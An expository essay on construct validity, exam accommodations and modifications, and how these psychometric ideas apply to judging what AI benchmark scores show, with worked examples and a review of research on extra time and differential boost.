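# Test accommodations, construct validity and AI systems that solve tasks by nonhuman routes

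## What a test score is taken to mean

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure abilities, knowledge and traits, mostly with tests. Students with disabilities often take exams under changed conditions, such as extra time or large print, and psychometricians have long had to work out whether the resulting scores mean the same thing as everyone else's. People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems have the same kind of problem when a system reaches correct answers by a method no human test-taker would use.

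A student with dyslexia, a learning disability that makes reading slow and error-prone, might sit a mathematics exam while an assistant reads the questions aloud. The student still does all of the mathematics, so a teacher can reasonably treat the result as a mathematics score. In a reading exam, the assistant would be doing part of the work being tested. Exam boards treat the two cases differently for this reason. For Functional Skills, a set of qualifications in everyday English, maths and digital skills, Pearson's *Reasonable Adjustments 2025-2026* (2025) permits a human reader in the maths, writing and digital assessments but not in the reading assessment.

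A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text. Suppose an evaluator gives one a science test with four options per question, but shows it only the options. Guessing would get about 25% right. If the model does clearly better, as models do on several well-known tests, the options alone must carry some information about which is correct. Some of the model's marks on the full test may then come from that information and have little to do with science.

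Whether the test-taker is a person using accommodations or an AI system, someone wants to infer an ability from a score, and the way the test-taker earned that score could undermine the inference. The comparison concerns only the logic of measurement and does not imply that disabled people are like machines.

### Constructs and validity

In psychometrics, a test's *construct* is the ability or attribute it is meant to measure. Reading comprehension, anxiety and skill in solving linear equations are all constructs. Examiners can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from the test taker's answers.

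*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. For a test of linear equations, the evidence might include a check that the questions cover the kinds of equation on the syllabus, interviews in which students explain how they solved them, and a comparison with the same students' coursework. The main professional guidance on such evidence is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American bodies for educational research, psychology and educational measurement have published together since 1966. As NCME's *Testing Standards* records, the three made the current edition, from 2014, free to read in 2021. (NCME is the measurement body, the National Council on Measurement in Education.)

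A score can mismeasure its construct in two standard ways. The first is *construct-irrelevant variance*, meaning differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. Sireci, Li and Scarpati, in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, give the example of a native Spanish-speaking student who may do worse on a mathematics test in English than on a parallel test in Spanish. Her English affects her score, although the examiners wanted to measure her mathematics.

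A little notation helps here. Write a student's observed score as

X = C + I + E

where C is the part that reflects the construct, I is the part that reflects some steady outside influence, and E is random error, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. Suppose that two students know the same mathematics and would each score 80 if nothing got in the way, but that slow reading costs one of them 15 marks. Leaving luck aside, they score 80 and 65, and the whole gap is construct-irrelevant. If both sit several versions of the exam, E tends to average out. I does not, because the slow reader loses about 15 marks every time. A test can therefore give very consistent results and still be consistently wrong about one student.

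Factors irrelevant to the construct can raise or lower a score. Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, a training module for people who work in testing, notes that barriers related to disability typically lower scores. Lovett also warns that a badly chosen change in testing conditions can add irrelevant variance. Such a change would probably raise scores, because a student who gets help with the skill being tested will score too high. Clues in the answer options of a multiple-choice test also raise a model's score.

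The second fault, *construct underrepresentation*, occurs when a test omits important parts of its construct. A reading test with only short factual paragraphs does not measure whether a child can follow a story. A programming test for AI systems may consist of short, self-contained functions, while working programmers spend much of the day on large codebases written by other people. A perfect score on such a test could be free of irrelevant variance and still be poor evidence of software engineering skill.

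Both faults depend on what someone wants to conclude from the score. Psychometricians therefore attach validity to an interpretation of a score for a particular use, and avoid calling a test valid or invalid outright. Lauress Wise, who co-chaired the committee behind the 2014 edition of the *Standards*, made this point at a launch briefing, in slides published as Camara (2014), *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. In one of Wise's examples, a school treats a score as proof that students have mastered a syllabus, so someone has to check the questions against the syllabus. In another, a college treats the same score as a forecast of success in a degree, so someone has to follow students up and see whether high scorers do better. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. Wise added that test users need more evidence when the consequences for people or society are serious.

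Suppose an AI model passes the written exam that medical graduates sit. The score is good evidence that the model can answer most questions of the kind found in that exam. A reader who takes the score to mean that the model can also safely advise patients needs much more evidence, because patients leave out symptoms and ask vague questions.

### Accommodations and modifications

An *accommodation* is a change in test conditions that removes a barrier and leaves the construct intact, while a *modification* is a change that alters the construct. *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) quotes the fuller definition in the *Standards*, which also requires accommodated scores to be comparable enough with ordinary ones that a school or a state can pool them. Scores from a modified test may not be comparable, and pooling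 them with ordinary scores risks averaging measurements of two different things.

The same change can be a suitable accommodation in one test but not in another, depending on the construct. The US Department of Justice's *ADA Requirements*, its guidance on disability law for testing organisations, gives the example of a basic calculator. A calculator may be suitable in an exam meant to test whether people can solve algebraic equations, where arithmetic is secondary, but likely not in one meant to test arithmetic itself.

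Whether reading aloud is a fair accommodation is harder to decide than the opening example suggests. Pearson bars a human reader from its Functional Skills reading assessment but allows a computer reader. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, gives the reasoning in its *Specifications in relation to the reasonable adjustment of general qualifications* (2017). Many reading assessments test whether the student understands a passage, and a person reading it aloud can convey extra meaning by tone of voice or facial expression, even without departing from the text. A machine adds much less. The distinction makes sense if "reading" means understanding a text. If an exam tested turning printed words into sounds, a computer reader would also be doing the work being tested, so Ofqual leaves exam boards to make sure that no student gains marks for reading skills they have not shown.

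Lovett accepts the distinction between accommodations and modifications in theory but observes that nobody usually knows whether a given change has kept scores comparable. Lovett therefore uses "accommodation" for both and treats comparability as a question for research. *Fairness and Test Adaptations for Students With Functional Impairments* questions the common practice of calling a change to the testing occasion an accommodation and a change to the test itself a modification. The chapter proposes classifying changes by evidence about the resulting scores. That seems right, since a calculator changes only the occasion and can still invalidate the scores on an arithmetic test. One way to get this evidence is to compare score gains, on the hypothesis that a proper accommodation helps students with disabilities more than it helps others.

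Researchers usually sort accommodations into four types, and a change of any type can become a modification, depending on the construct the test is meant to measure.

| Family | Examples | Where it would alter the construct |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Braille, large print, questions read aloud | Reading aloud, in a test of decoding printed words |
| Response | A laptop, a scribe who writes down dictated answers | A scribe, in a test of spelling |
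| Timing | Extra time, breaks, a test spread over several days | Extra time, in a test of typing speed |
| Setting | A small group, a private room | A private room, in a test of concentration amid noise |

The law requires accommodations because exams control entry to universities, professions and trades. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act covers organisations that offer exams for admission, licensing and certification. They must run each exam so that the result reflects the person's aptitude or achievement rather than their impaired skills, "except where those skills are the factors that the examination purports to measure". This exception writes the distinction between accommodation and modification into law. Since 1997, a separate law has required states to include all schoolchildren with disabilities in their assessments, with accommodations where appropriate. States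 have applied it very unevenly. Rodriguez and Thurlow report that the share of students with disabilities assigned accommodations has ranged from 0.7% to 89.9%, depending on the state, grade and subject.

In England, section 96 of the *Equality Act 2010* requires exam boards to make "reasonable adjustments" for disabled candidates. The Act's official notes explain that a regulator may limit this duty, for example by banning readers in the part of an English exam that tests independent reading. Ofqual, the regulator, must weigh the disadvantage to disabled candidates against the need for a qualification to be a reliable guide to what its holder knows and can do, and against public confidence in it. Exam boards may therefore change the conditions of an exam but not the pass mark. If a grade A starts at 70 marks, a disabled candidate with 69 gets a B, as any other candidate would.

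American law also forbids "flagging", the practice of marking a score to show that the candidate had an accommodation. The Justice Department objects that a flag reveals a disability and suggests that the score is undeserved. Flagging would also have let the testing organisation pass any doubt about what a score means on to whoever reads it. Without flags, an admissions officer will read all the scores alike, so the organisation has to settle what an accommodated score means before it grants the accommodation.

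### How AI systems sit tests

Developers and researchers compare AI systems using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. The main result is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. For multiple-choice questions, a program compares the model's choices with an answer key. For programming tasks, it runs the model's code and checks that the code does what it should. A person or a second model judges essays and other open-ended work against a list of criteria.

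Test conditions matter at least as much for models as for people, and evaluators can vary them far more. A model's *tools* are the software it can use while it works, such as a calculator, a search engine or a program that runs code. Its *computing budget* is the amount of computation the evaluator allows it for a task. Many models write out long working before they answer, so an evaluator can set the budget by capping the length of that working. An evaluator can also allow more time, more attempts, or several copies of the model working at once.

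The number of attempts a model is allowed can greatly change its score. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in a benchmark and its attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, it will score about 30%. If the evaluator allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰, or about 97%. Both figures are accurate, but they support different claims. The higher one is a fair guide to usefulness when someone can easily tell a right attempt from a wrong one, as with code that either runs or crashes, but it would be badly misleading for medical advice.

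The Justice Department wrote its calculator rule for people, but by analogy it extends naturally to AI models that use tools. A calculator removes an obstacle if a benchmark is meant to show whether a model can solve physics problems, but it supplies the answer if the benchmark is meant to show whether the model can do arithmetic unaided. The analogy is imperfect because a candidate is separate from the calculator and the certificate is about the candidate, whereas customers often buy an AI model and its tools as one product. A claim about the whole product can properly include what the tools contribute.

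### Two ways to be wrong

People who infer an ability from a test score can make two errors. They can credit an ability that is absent, as when a student who cannot read passes a reading exam because somebody else read the passage aloud, or when a model earns marks on a science test by using clues in the answer options. They can also miss an ability that is present. A student with dyslexia may fail a mathematics exam because nobody read the questions aloud. A model that can solve a problem may get no marks because it wrote "one half" where the scoring program expected "0.5", or because it reached its compute limit before finishing.

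Group figures rarely show which error is occurring. Lovett reproduces numbers the *New York Times* published in 2019 on "504 plans", the documents in which American schools record a disabled student's accommodations. In schools in the top 1% by income, 5.8% of students had such a plan, compared with 1.5% in the bottom 1%. Poor students may lack help they need, so that their scores understate what they know, or rich students may get help they do not need, so that their scores overstate it. The percentages are consistent with either explanation or both.

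Steps that make a test less likely to miss a skill tend to make it more likely to credit a skill the test-taker lacks, and vice versa. A generous rule on extra time helps more students whom the time limit would have held back, but it also raises the scores of more students who are slow at the skill being tested. Giving a model generous tools and budgets has a similar effect. Which error matters more depends on how the score will be used. A board that licenses surgeons will worry most about crediting skill that isn't there, while someone checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack will worry more about missing an ability.

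An unusual route to an answer is not in itself an error of either kind. A blind student who reads an exam in Braille takes in the questions by a route that most candidates could not use, but this does not make the score less valid. If a model multiplies by a method that no school teaches and gets the right products for numbers of every size, it can multiply. But a model that has only learned that the longest option in a certain benchmark is usually correct will fail when the options are equally long. This shortcut is a problem because it fails on the kind of tasks the benchmark is meant to represent. The unusual multiplication method would also be a problem if the claim were that the model multiplies the way a pupil does, for example because a teacher wanted to use it to predict pupils' mistakes.

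## Stating the claim and sorting what the task demands

Anyone judging a score first needs to write down what they want to conclude from it. "She is good at maths" is too vague. A more specific claim, such as "She can solve the linear equations on the ninth-grade syllabus, given as much time as she needs", prevents some later disputes because it makes clear that neither her speed nor her geometry matters.

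The next step is to list the task's demands and sort them into two groups. *Target skills* are those the examiners want to measure. *Access skills* are those people need to take the test but which the examiners are not trying to measure. Lovett gives the example of an exam in a psychometrics class. The target skills include calculating the standard error of measurement and putting a confidence interval around a score. The access skills include reading the questions, concentrating until the end, and filling in small circles with a pencil, and a student who knows psychometrics well could still be unable to hold the pencil.

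An accommodation should make up for a weak access skill, never a weak target skill. Whether a skill is an access skill or a target skill depends on the claim. Lovett counts recalling material under time pressure as an access skill in the psychometrics class, but it would probably be a target skill in an exam for air traffic controllers.

### Phillips's five questions

In 1994 S. E. Phillips published five questions for testing organisations to ask before granting an accommodation. Lovett teaches an updated version and applies it to a candidate who wants extra time on a certification test for a health care profession.

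1. *Will the accommodation change the psychometric properties of the test?* These properties include how consistent the scores are, which questions people tend to get right or wrong together, and how well the scores predict other outcomes. The organisation would look for research that compares standard and extended time on this test or similar ones.
2. *Will it compromise the measurement of target skills?* Here the organisation breaks each task into steps and asks content experts and users of the scores which steps belong to the construct. If the job involves calculating drug doses in emergencies, speed may well be a target skill, and extra time would hide a weakness that matters.
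3. *Would it boost the performance of nondisabled students?* If everyone gains, the change may be helping with the target skill, or the standard test may be putting a pointless obstacle in everyone's way. Lovett advises going back to the second question, or considering the change for all candidates.
4. *Can students with disabilities adapt to the standard conditions?* The organisation reads the candidate's documents for evidence that extra time is a need and not a preference.
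5. *Is the decision process itself reliable and valid?* The organisation checks its standards for documenting a disability and its procedure for reviewing the documents. If two reviewers would decide the same case differently, the accommodation depends partly on who opened the file.

The fourth question is only partly about what a score means. Lovett would have schools consider teaching or treatment before or alongside accommodations, which may help a student in the long run. But a score earned today with an obstacle in place is still too low, even if the student could learn to cope with that obstacle after a year of practice.

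Researchers also disagree about where to start. Much research on accommodations has treated a change as appropriate only if it produces a *differential boost*, a larger gain for test-takers with a disability than for those without. In *Testing Adaptations*, Dembitzer and Kettler (2018) argue that defining the construct is more central and that evidence other than differential boost may be a better first step.

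*Keeping Score for All* (2004), a National Research Council book on accommodations in large American assessments, gives a supporting example. A class takes a spelling test, then a week later takes a second one in which anybody may ask for a dictionary. Suppose that students who are still learning English do better the second time and native speakers do not, perhaps because the native speakers were already near full marks or didn't bother to ask for a dictionary. The gains have the pattern expected of a valid accommodation, yet the second test no longer measures spelling. Nobody could find this fault from the gains alone, but it is obvious from the list of skills the test is meant to measure.

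### The same change on two tests

Suppose a physics student has to work out how far a car travels in 7.5 seconds if it starts from rest and accelerates at 3.2 metres per second squared. The student must recognise constant acceleration, recall that distance is ½at², and substitute the numbers. The calculator only evaluates ½ × 3.2 × 7.5², which gives 90 metres. If the claim is about physics, arithmetic is an access skill and the calculator is harmless. If an arithmetic test set "½ × 3.2 × 7.5²" as the whole question, the student would press the same keys, but the calculator would do everything the examiners wanted to measure.

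Even in physics, the calculator's functions matter. If the examiners want students to recall the formula, they have to forbid calculators that store notes.

A single exam can allow a tool in some parts and bar it in others. *Articulating Validation Arguments*, a chapter of the National Academies Press's *Keeping Score for All*, reports that in the early 2000s the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American schoolchildren, allowed calculators for about a third of its mathematics assessment. NAEP barred them from the parts that tested computation.

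The same chapter's analysis of the skills involved in NAEP helps show what reading aloud may include. In mathematics, understanding written text is an access skill but mathematical vocabulary is a target skill, so a person reading the questions aloud may pronounce "perpendicular" but must not explain it.

NAEP's reading assessment is meant to measure how well students understand written text. In *Validity Issues in Accommodating Reading Tests*, Sireci (2008) concluded that reading the passages aloud to students is likely to change the construct, and described a common fear that it turns a test of reading comprehension into one of listening. Sireci also cites an unpublished study that points the other way, in which the same two underlying factors accounted for the pattern of answers on a reading test with and without reading aloud. This is fairly weak evidence that the construct stayed the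 same, because questions could group together in the same way whether students read a passage or heard it.

Experiments can measure how many marks students gain when a test is read aloud to them, but they cannot establish whether decoding print is part of the construct. NAEP's designers had not specified in their framework whether it was, so the National Research Council's committee found it difficult to determine whether reading aloud was appropriate for the reading assessment.

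### From the score to the conclusion

The committee recommended writing out the whole argument for a score, and gave the example of Sue, a fourth-grader who gets NAEP reading questions wrong. Her answers are the *data*, and the *claim* is that she reads below the basic level for her grade. The *warrant* is the general rule that links the two, here that children who read at the basic level can connect a text to their own experience. Research on reading provides the *backing* for the rule. An *alternative explanation* is that Sue could not see the print. *Rebuttal data* bear on that alternative, such as a record that she has a visual impairment and took the test in ordinary type. The committee thinks an accommodation should make the alternative explanation less plausible and leave the rest of the argument intact, as large print would for Sue.

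A low score often has several alternative explanations. Tina, another pupil in the National Academies Press chapter, is learning English and gets a low mark on a passage about how American colonists kept warm in winter. She may know little about fireplaces and icy bedrooms. She may have understood the passage but written her answer in poor English, or the scorer may have marked down her English when the question was about comprehension. Test developers can address the first problem by trying passages out on a wider range of pupils, the second by letting Tina dictate or answer in her first language, and the third by training scorers better. Extra time might not help with any of these problems.

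The committee drew on the work of the psychometrician Michael Kane, who treats validation as checking every inference between a score and its use. If a student takes a mathematics test with the questions read aloud, and the school concludes from the score that the student is ready for algebra, the school is making at least four inferences.

| Inference | How it could fail | Evidence that would help |
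|---|---|---|
| From the answers to the score | A scorer marks down correct mathematics because of poor English | Scorer training, and a second scorer for a sample of papers |
| From the score to the target skill | The reader's tone of voice gives answers away | Expert analysis of the questions, and students who think aloud as they work |
| From this score to the same meaning as an ordinary score | Reading aloud changes the skill or makes the questions easier | Studies of differential boost and of differential item functioning |
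| From the target skill to readiness for algebra | Algebra lessons require students to read alone | Later grades in algebra |

A question shows *differential item functioning* when people with the same overall ability but from different groups succeed on it at different rates. The Center for Assessment's *A Framework to Support States in the Selection, Documentation, and Use* recommends studies of differential item functioning to check that an accommodation has not changed a test's difficulty, and differential boost studies to check that it has not changed the construct. If nobody has checked the last row of the table, excellent scoring will not show that the student is ready for algebra.

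### Three claims about an AI system

The psychometricians who developed this procedure had students in mind, but nothing in it requires a human test-taker. The range of claims changes for AI systems. People use benchmark scores to support at least three claims, often without distinguishing them.

A claim about an AI system can be one of three kinds. The first is that the system can produce a certain result, such as a German translation of a company's manuals. The second is that it has an ability that extends to new tasks, such as solving school word problems that nobody has written yet. The third is that it works as humans do, which would have to be true before a model could stand in for pupils in trials of exam questions.

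How a demand is sorted depends on the claim. Suppose a model has to give its answer in a strict format that another program can read. If the claim is that the model and that program can process invoices together, producing the format is part of the target. If the claim is about mathematical ability, producing the format is an access skill. If the claim is that the model works as humans do, how it reaches its answers is also part of the target.

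In the table below, "fails" means that the score no longer supports the claim, which other evidence might still show to be true.

| Route to the correct answer | It can bring about the outcome | Its ability extends to new tasks | It works as humans do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a calculator or other tool | Holds if users will have the tool | Holds for the model with its tool, fails for the model alone | Fails, unless people would use the tool in the same way |
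| Recalls the answer from its training data | Holds for the tasks it has memorised | Fails | Fails, unless people would also answer from memory |
| Uses clues in the answer options | Fails if the real task has no options | Fails | Fails, unless people use the same clues |
| Makes many attempts, from which a checker picks one | Holds if users have such a checker | Holds with the checker, fails for single attempts | Usually fails |
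| Applies a reliable method that no person would use | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The claims need separating because recall from training data affects them differently. If a model recalled its answers, its score is not good evidence that it can work out new chemistry, but that doesn't reassure someone who fears the model could recite a dangerous recipe. Philosophers disagree about whether a reliable but alien method counts as competence, though the claim about new tasks can be supported without settling that question.

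Larger claims need more support. *Rigor in AI* (2025) discusses a benchmark score that could be taken to show either that a system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook or that it has reached "human-expert-level mathematical reasoning". The second reading requires an account of what mathematical reasoning is, what counts as expert level, and why the benchmark measures either. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) makes the general point with Kane's image of a bridge, in which each inference is a span and a more ambitious conclusion needs more spans.

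Each inference in the argument must also build on the one before it. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a developer tests a model on questions about legal texts supplied to it, and a law firm studies memos that an AI product drafted and the firm's lawyers reviewed. Both studies may be sound, and both concern "legal work", but the firm's result does not build on the developer's because the firm tested a different system on different tasks, with lawyers correcting the output. Citing the two together wrongly suggests that these separate findings form a chain of evidence.

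### How often benchmark developers define what they measure

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how developers of language-model benchmarks handle these steps. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered questions about the phenomenon it was supposed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

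Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning the term had many possible meanings or no clear one. Roughly three in five benchmarks therefore had either no definition or a contested one. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

These percentages are approximate. Second reviewers checked a sample of 46 papers, and agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The percentages also exclude benchmarks that AI companies released without a conference paper. A contested definition is a much smaller fault than a missing one. If developers state what they mean by "harmlessness", a reader who dislikes the definition can still use it to sort the task's demands.

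*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further, concluding that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack construct validity or evidence for it. This is too harsh when only the evidence is missing, because a benchmark without published evidence may still measure what its developers intended. Still, nobody should rely on it for much until someone has checked.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

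- define the phenomenon;
- measure it and nothing else;
- choose tasks that represent the whole range;
- acknowledge the limits of reused data;
- prepare for test questions leaking into training data;
- use statistics to compare models;
- analyse the errors;
- justify the benchmark's construct validity.

The second amounts to separating target skills from access skills. In the review, 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which can itself be difficult for a model. The reviewers suggest testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting error is not counted as a reasoning failure. Similarly, if a task needs background knowledge that the developers do not want to measure, they should test that knowledge directly and adjust the scores.

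Bean and colleagues work through GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. Its creators wanted to measure multi-step reasoning, but the problems also demand reading comprehension and arithmetic. The creators treated arithmetic as an access skill and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues agree with that classification but would build support for arithmetic into the benchmark, because otherwise scores will differ between teams that provide a calculator and teams that don't. For example, a model could answer with an expression such as "12 × 7 − 5" and leave the scoring program to evaluate it. They consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics but are more cautious about its use as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

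### When the construct is vague

A sceptic could accept this for spelling and arithmetic but doubt that it works for "reasoning" or "theory of mind" (understanding what other people believe and want). We can't say which of a task's demands belong to reasoning if we can't say what reasoning is.

The objection is reasonable, but a vague definition usually prevents only some decisions. NAEP's designers left it unclear whether decoding print was part of reading, so it was impossible to decide whether the test could be read aloud. The decision about large print was unaffected, because no sensible definition of reading includes good eyesight. Similarly, no serious account of reasoning includes writing "0.5" because a scoring program rejects "one half". Where a full definition is out of reach, Bean and colleagues suggest starting with such exclusions, for example by stating that repeating a memorised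 answer is not reasoning.

Developers can also choose one meaning and state it. *The Benchmark Trap* describes a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that separates the *background concept*, the loose everyday idea, from the *systematised concept*, the definition adopted for the test. People can still dispute whether the definition is good, but they can now use it to sort the task's demands.

Reynolds would avoid the problem by making narrower claims. A law firm can find out whether a tool drafts acceptable memos on its own cases without any theory of legal reasoning. That works for the firm, but it doesn't support a claim about legal reasoning, which is often what developers and the public care about.

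Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, wants to keep the claim that a model can reason and specify what it implies. People who hear this claim will assume that the model has a range of related abilities, as a person would. Freiesleben therefore proposes that researchers first write down a *nomological network*, a map of how a construct such as reasoning should relate to narrower tasks and to other abilities. One such map from research on human intelligence links reasoning to tasks such as continuing a number sequence and predicts that people who reason well will tend to have good working memory. Researchers would then build a benchmark for each task and check whether the scores of many models correlate as predicted.

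Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. This could mean that the benchmarks are bad or that the human map of abilities does not fit machines, and we cannot tell which from the correlations between scores. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first, because methods for designing them are still immature. This is a reasonable starting point, but it risks dismissing a real difference between models and people as measurement error.

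Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) offer a more practical reply in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote rubrics that rate a test question from 0 to 5 or more on each of 18 demands, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and the length of the task. A further rating records how hard the answer is to guess. After checking that ratings by GPT-4o, a language model, agreed well with those of five people, they used it to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a good model from a better one.

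Such differences may explain some of the disagreement over whether AI can reason. Microsoft's project summary, *ADeLe*, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right, on kinds of task that were new to the forecasting program. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 75% on entirely new benchmarks. Categories that predict results this well can't be hopelessly vague.

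Even with the rubrics, the evaluator has to choose the claim by deciding which of the 18 demands are target skills. The rubrics also describe the question, not how a particular model answers it. The length rubric, for instance, depends on how long a competent person would take. A question may score high for logical reasoning because a person would have to reason it through, even though a model that has seen it before only needs to remember the answer. Zhou and colleagues try to allow for this by rating how unusual each question is, but a low rating only means that a model may have seen something similar.

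## What experiments on exam accommodations have found

Once examiners have sorted a test's demands into target and access skills, they can predict how an accommodation should affect scores. On a mathematics test where reading is only an access skill, hearing the questions read aloud should help students who read poorly and make little difference to anyone else. Researchers have tested such predictions since at least the 1980s, mostly for extra time and reading aloud.

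Experiments on exam accommodations usually compare students with and without a disability, both under standard conditions and with the accommodation. If researchers tested only students with dyslexia and found that extra time raised their scores by 12 marks, they could not tell whether it had removed an obstacle that only those students face or would help anyone as much. Researchers either assign each student to one condition at random, or have every student take two equivalent versions of the test, one under each condition, and vary the order so that practice does not favour either condition.

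They then compare the gains:

boost = (gain of students with a disability) − (gain of other students)

Suppose the average marks in an invented experiment are as follows.

| Group | Standard conditions | With the accommodation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with a disability | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| Other students | 60 | 63 | 3 |

The boost is 12 − 3 = 9 marks. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, because the effect of the accommodation depends on who receives it. The disabled students still score lower than the others, but that is not evidence against the accommodation, since the two groups may differ in what they know.

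Tests use different scales, so researchers often divide a gain by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. They call the result an *effect size*. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 marks, a gain of 5 marks is an effect size of 0.5.

### How much the other students may gain

Under the strict form of the *interaction hypothesis*, an accommodation should raise the scores of students who need it and leave everyone else's unchanged. In 2000 G. E. Zuriff examined a version of this idea for extra time, called the *maximum potential thesis*, which holds that students without disabilities already do as well as they can within the time limit, so more time will not help them. The invented result fails this standard because students without disabilities gained 3 marks. It meets the weaker standard of differential boost because they gained less than the disabled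 students did.

According to Sireci and colleagues, Zuriff reviewed five experiments on extra time from 1984 to 1993, four of them unpublished dissertations. Students with learning disabilities did better with more time in 31 of 32 comparisons, but students without disabilities also did better in half of them. Zuriff concluded that the evidence did not support the thesis that extra time helps only students with disabilities. The results varied by test, however. All six comparisons on the ACT, an American college admissions test, fitted the thesis, but none of the four on the GRE, a test for graduate school admission, did.

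Sireci and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about accommodations in general, including those for English learners. Of the more than 150 papers they found, only 38 analysed scores from accommodated tests, and only 21 of those were experiments. In most of the studies, every group scored higher with the accommodation, and the students it was designed for usually gained more. They therefore proposed a revised interaction hypothesis, which requires only that those students gain more than others and so amounts to differential boost. They added that gains by other students do not make an accommodation unfair, because the standard conditions may be too strict for everybody.

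This is a good defence of the accommodated scores, but the other students still have a complaint. If the pass mark in the invented example were 62, the average student without a disability would fail with 60 but pass with the accommodation. Changing the conditions for everyone may fix this, but until that happens, whether some students pass will depend on the rule about who gets the accommodation.

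### Extra time

*Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025), a review for Ofqual, covers 37 studies of extra time given without other accommodations. Thirty-two came from the United States, and 17 concerned university-level tests. Most of the 37 studies found that at least some students gained. Students with disabilities often gained more than others, but in some studies everyone gained about equally, in a few only the disabled students gained, and in rare cases nobody did. Cuff and colleagues drew no general conclusion except that the effect depends on the test and the students.

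On average, extra time may help students with disabilities only slightly more than it helps others. Sireci and colleagues describe a 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Chiu and Pearson, who found an average effect of 0.37 for students with disabilities and 0.30 for others, a difference of 0.07. Chiu and Pearson warned, however, that results varied too much for the averages to mean much.

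Admissions data provide a rough estimate for a much larger group, but students were not randomly assigned to extra time. Camara, Copeland and Rothschild compared students who took the SAT, another American admissions test, in two successive school years. Students with learning disabilities who had standard time first and extra time second gained 44.6 points on the verbal test and 38.1 in mathematics. Students without disabilities who had standard time both times gained 12.9 and 11.8, presumably from practice and further schooling. Extra time might explain the difference of about 32 verbal points and 26 mathematics points. Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley estimated that 50% more time would be worth about 10 verbal points and 20 mathematics points to students without disabilities. Together, the estimates suggest that extra time helps students with learning disabilities more than other students,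 by about 22 points on the verbal test and 6 in mathematics. These figures could be quite inaccurate because they combine results from different groups of students.

The gap between the two subjects fits a pattern in other research. Cawthon, Ho and colleagues (2009), in *Multiple Constructs and Effects of Accommodations on Accommodated Test Scores*, concluded that extra time seems to matter more on tasks with heavy language demands. Studies found that it especially helped students with disabilities on complex mathematics problems that involved reading and writing, but not on tests of pure calculation.

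Reviewers can disagree about how to classify even a single study. When Huesman and Frisbie gave American sixth-graders extra time on a reading test, the average score of pupils with learning disabilities rose by 0.61 of a school grade. The average for other pupils rose by 0.38 in one district and 0.09 in another. Sireci and colleagues count this as a larger gain for the pupils with disabilities, while Cuff and colleagues report that the two groups improved at a similar rate.

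Lewandowski and colleagues found in studies published in 2007, 2008 and 2013 that students without disabilities gained more from extra time than students with learning disabilities or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers had deliberately set time limits so tight that everyone was short of time even with the extra minutes.

### How the time limit shapes the boost

A test is *speeded* if its time limit stops some test-takers from considering every item. Speededness can explain much of the disagreement between these studies.

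Imagine two groups of students who know the subject equally well and correctly answer 80% of the questions they reach. Most students get through one question a minute. Students with a reading disability get through three questions every four minutes. Standard time is 40 minutes and extra time is 60. A student's expected score is

0.8 × (the number of questions on the test, or speed × minutes, whichever is smaller).

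The next table gives the scores for tests of four lengths.

| Questions on the test | Other students: standard → extra time | Slower students: standard → extra time | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 → 16 | 16 → 16 | 0 |
| 40 | 32 → 32 | 24 → 32 | 8 |
| 50 | 32 → 40 | 24 → 36 | 4 |
| 100 | 32 → 48 | 24 → 36 | −4 |

The students and the extra time are the same in every row. With 20 questions, everybody finishes early and nobody gains. With 40, only the slower students run out of time, so only they gain, as the maximum potential thesis predicts. With 50, everyone gains, but the slower students gain more. With 100, nobody finishes, and the faster students gain more from each added minute, as in the studies by Lewandowski and colleagues.

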